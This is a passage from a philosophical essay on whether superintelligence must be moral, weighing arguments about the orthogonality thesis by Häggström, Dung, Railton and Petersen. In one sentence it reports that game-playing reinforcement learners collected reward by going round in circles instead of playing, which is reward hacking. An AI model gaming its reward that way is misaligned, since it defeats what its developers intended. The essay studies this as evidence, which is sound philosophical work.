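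Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine captures the paperclip machine, can read its goals, and tells it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip machine refuses, and will maintain a mountain-sized heap of them if it obeys. The paperclip machine gives up its original goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. Such cases show that reasoning can change final goals, but not that it improves them.

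People sometimes change their final goals for no such purpose, so defenders of the thesis have to explain why a machine would differ. Dung offers two answers. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems weak, because hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of a cause. His second answer is that machines may acquire goals differently. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a reward that its developers have specified. Developers can train such programs to excel at collecting almost any reward, however pointless. Some programs trained on video games have learned to collect reward by going round in circles instead of playing.

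Dung admits that this evidence is limited, because nobody knows whether training on just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. Peter Railton has suggested a reason to doubt that it could. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root, so that we couldn't easily remove one ability without damaging the other. This is the most promising support I know of for the idea that competence brings recognition of ethical considerations, and it may also support the stronger idea that competence brings a tendency to respond to them. But as Dung points out, Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral.

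Häggström goes further than Dung and says that all intelligence may be instrumental. On his view, "killing all humans has negative utility" is false from the Go program's standpoint, because for the program, "negative utility" just means fewer wins. He then concedes that this reasoning assumes machines can have stable final goals of that kind, which the Tall Order would rule out. So his argument can't be used to refute a moral realist, who thinks some things are bad regardless of standpoint.

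### Petersen on learning what one's goal is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show that a machine could reason its way to ethics from the goal we gave it. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Programmers can't spell out a complex goal in advance. Told to make paperclips, a machine would need to know whether staples count, and whether a clip still counts if it is too small to hold any paper. So it has to learn what its final goal is.
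2. It can't learn this by testing possible goals against some deeper goal, because the deeper one would then be its real final goal. It has to look for the version of its goal that coheres best with everything else it believes and pursues.
3. Coherence over time requires it to plan together with its later selves. Software can be copied and split, so there is no sharp line between its later selves and other machines that carry on its project. Petersen calls all of these its successors.
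4. The machine is itself a successor of its human designers, and they carry on the projects of other people. So other people's goals bear on what its own goal is.
5. To work out one's goals by making them cohere with everybody's is more or less to reason ethically.

The machine would then realise that people want paperclips in order to hold paper together, and would not turn people into paperclips. Petersen says this is the best case he can make, and puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He admits that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as maximising the number of objects of a certain alloy, shape and size.

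Petersen also uses Parfit's man against Bostrom. In Street's version, a woman called Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will try to cancel the painful operation she has booked for that day, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom holds that intelligent agents usually have reason to keep their final goals unchanged, but Hortense's seem to change twice a week, and Petersen concludes that she is instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's standards. Yet in hiring the thugs she would be following Bostrom's principle, since they would stop her from thwarting her Monday goal on Tuesday.

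Smith had to explain why an agent who cares about her later self must also care about strangers. Petersen's third step improves on Smith's argument in one way, since copying makes it hard to say where a machine ends and others begin. But the paperclip machine cares about its successors because they will go on making paperclips, and the people it might melt down for their iron have no part in that project. Blurring the line between the machine and its copies therefore doesn't blur the line between the machine and those people.

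The fourth step looks back to what the machine's makers wanted, but finding that out is different from wanting it too. Suppose Ana's parents brought her up to take over the family shop. She may understand exactly what they hoped for and go to sea instead. Petersen can answer that Ana already has ends of her own, whereas the machine is still finding out what its goal is, so the designers' intentions may be the best evidence it has. But those intentions are evidence about its goal only if its goal is to do what the designers meant. If the designers gave it that goal, its good behaviour comes from the goal and not from its intelligence.

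The last step has a difficulty that Petersen himself mentions in connection with Korsgaard. Gibbard's Caligula takes account of everyone's goals in order to frustrate them. To get an ethical result, the machine has to count other people's goals in their favour, which coherence alone doesn't require.

An undated forum post, *Value convergence through rational inquiry*, makes a more modest claim than Petersen's, that some goals point to properties an agent can investigate, and that the orthogonality thesis doesn't prevent agents with such goals from converging through inquiry. This is plausible. A machine that aimed to do whatever was truly just, if there is a truth about that, might have discovered in 1800, before most people admitted it, that slavery was wrong. But somebody has to give the machine that aim. Häggström makes the same point when he says that if a paperclip machine would switch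 to a worthier goal on finding one, its goal was never simply to make paperclips.

### What is possible and what is likely

Some critics think the orthogonality thesis is beside the point even if it is true. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the complete separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, since perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms make good decisions. That may well be true of animals, and Bostrom would agree that evolved creatures are likely to care about food, injury and offspring, but his point was that a machine need not. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, complains that people defend the thesis as a bare possibility and then use it as though it showed that hostile AI was likely. This is a fair complaint about some arguments for AI risk. But the question here is whether intelligence *must* bring moral constraints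 with it, and the mere possibility of intelligence without them is enough to show that it need not.

Evidence about people doesn't settle what is likely, either. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Perhaps intelligence helped them see what was wrong with it. But they also grew up among other people and had the usual human capacity for sympathy, so we can't tell from their example what intelligence would do in something that had neither.

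Present language models are capable and usually give decent moral advice, but we can't tell whether their intelligence has anything to do with it. Most of them would probably tell Ana to stop for the man in the road. They learn from a great deal of human writing, which is full of moral judgments, and their developers then train them to behave in ways the developers have chosen. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a 2026 article, describes a 79-page "constitution" that the company Anthropic published in January of that year to set out the values and behaviour it intends for its model, Claude. Bad behaviour is equally weak evidence for the orthogonality thesis, because models can learn that from human writing too. A cleaner test would need a system that became highly capable without learning from people at all. Some chess programs have done this by playing against themselves, but chess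 involves no moral decisions.
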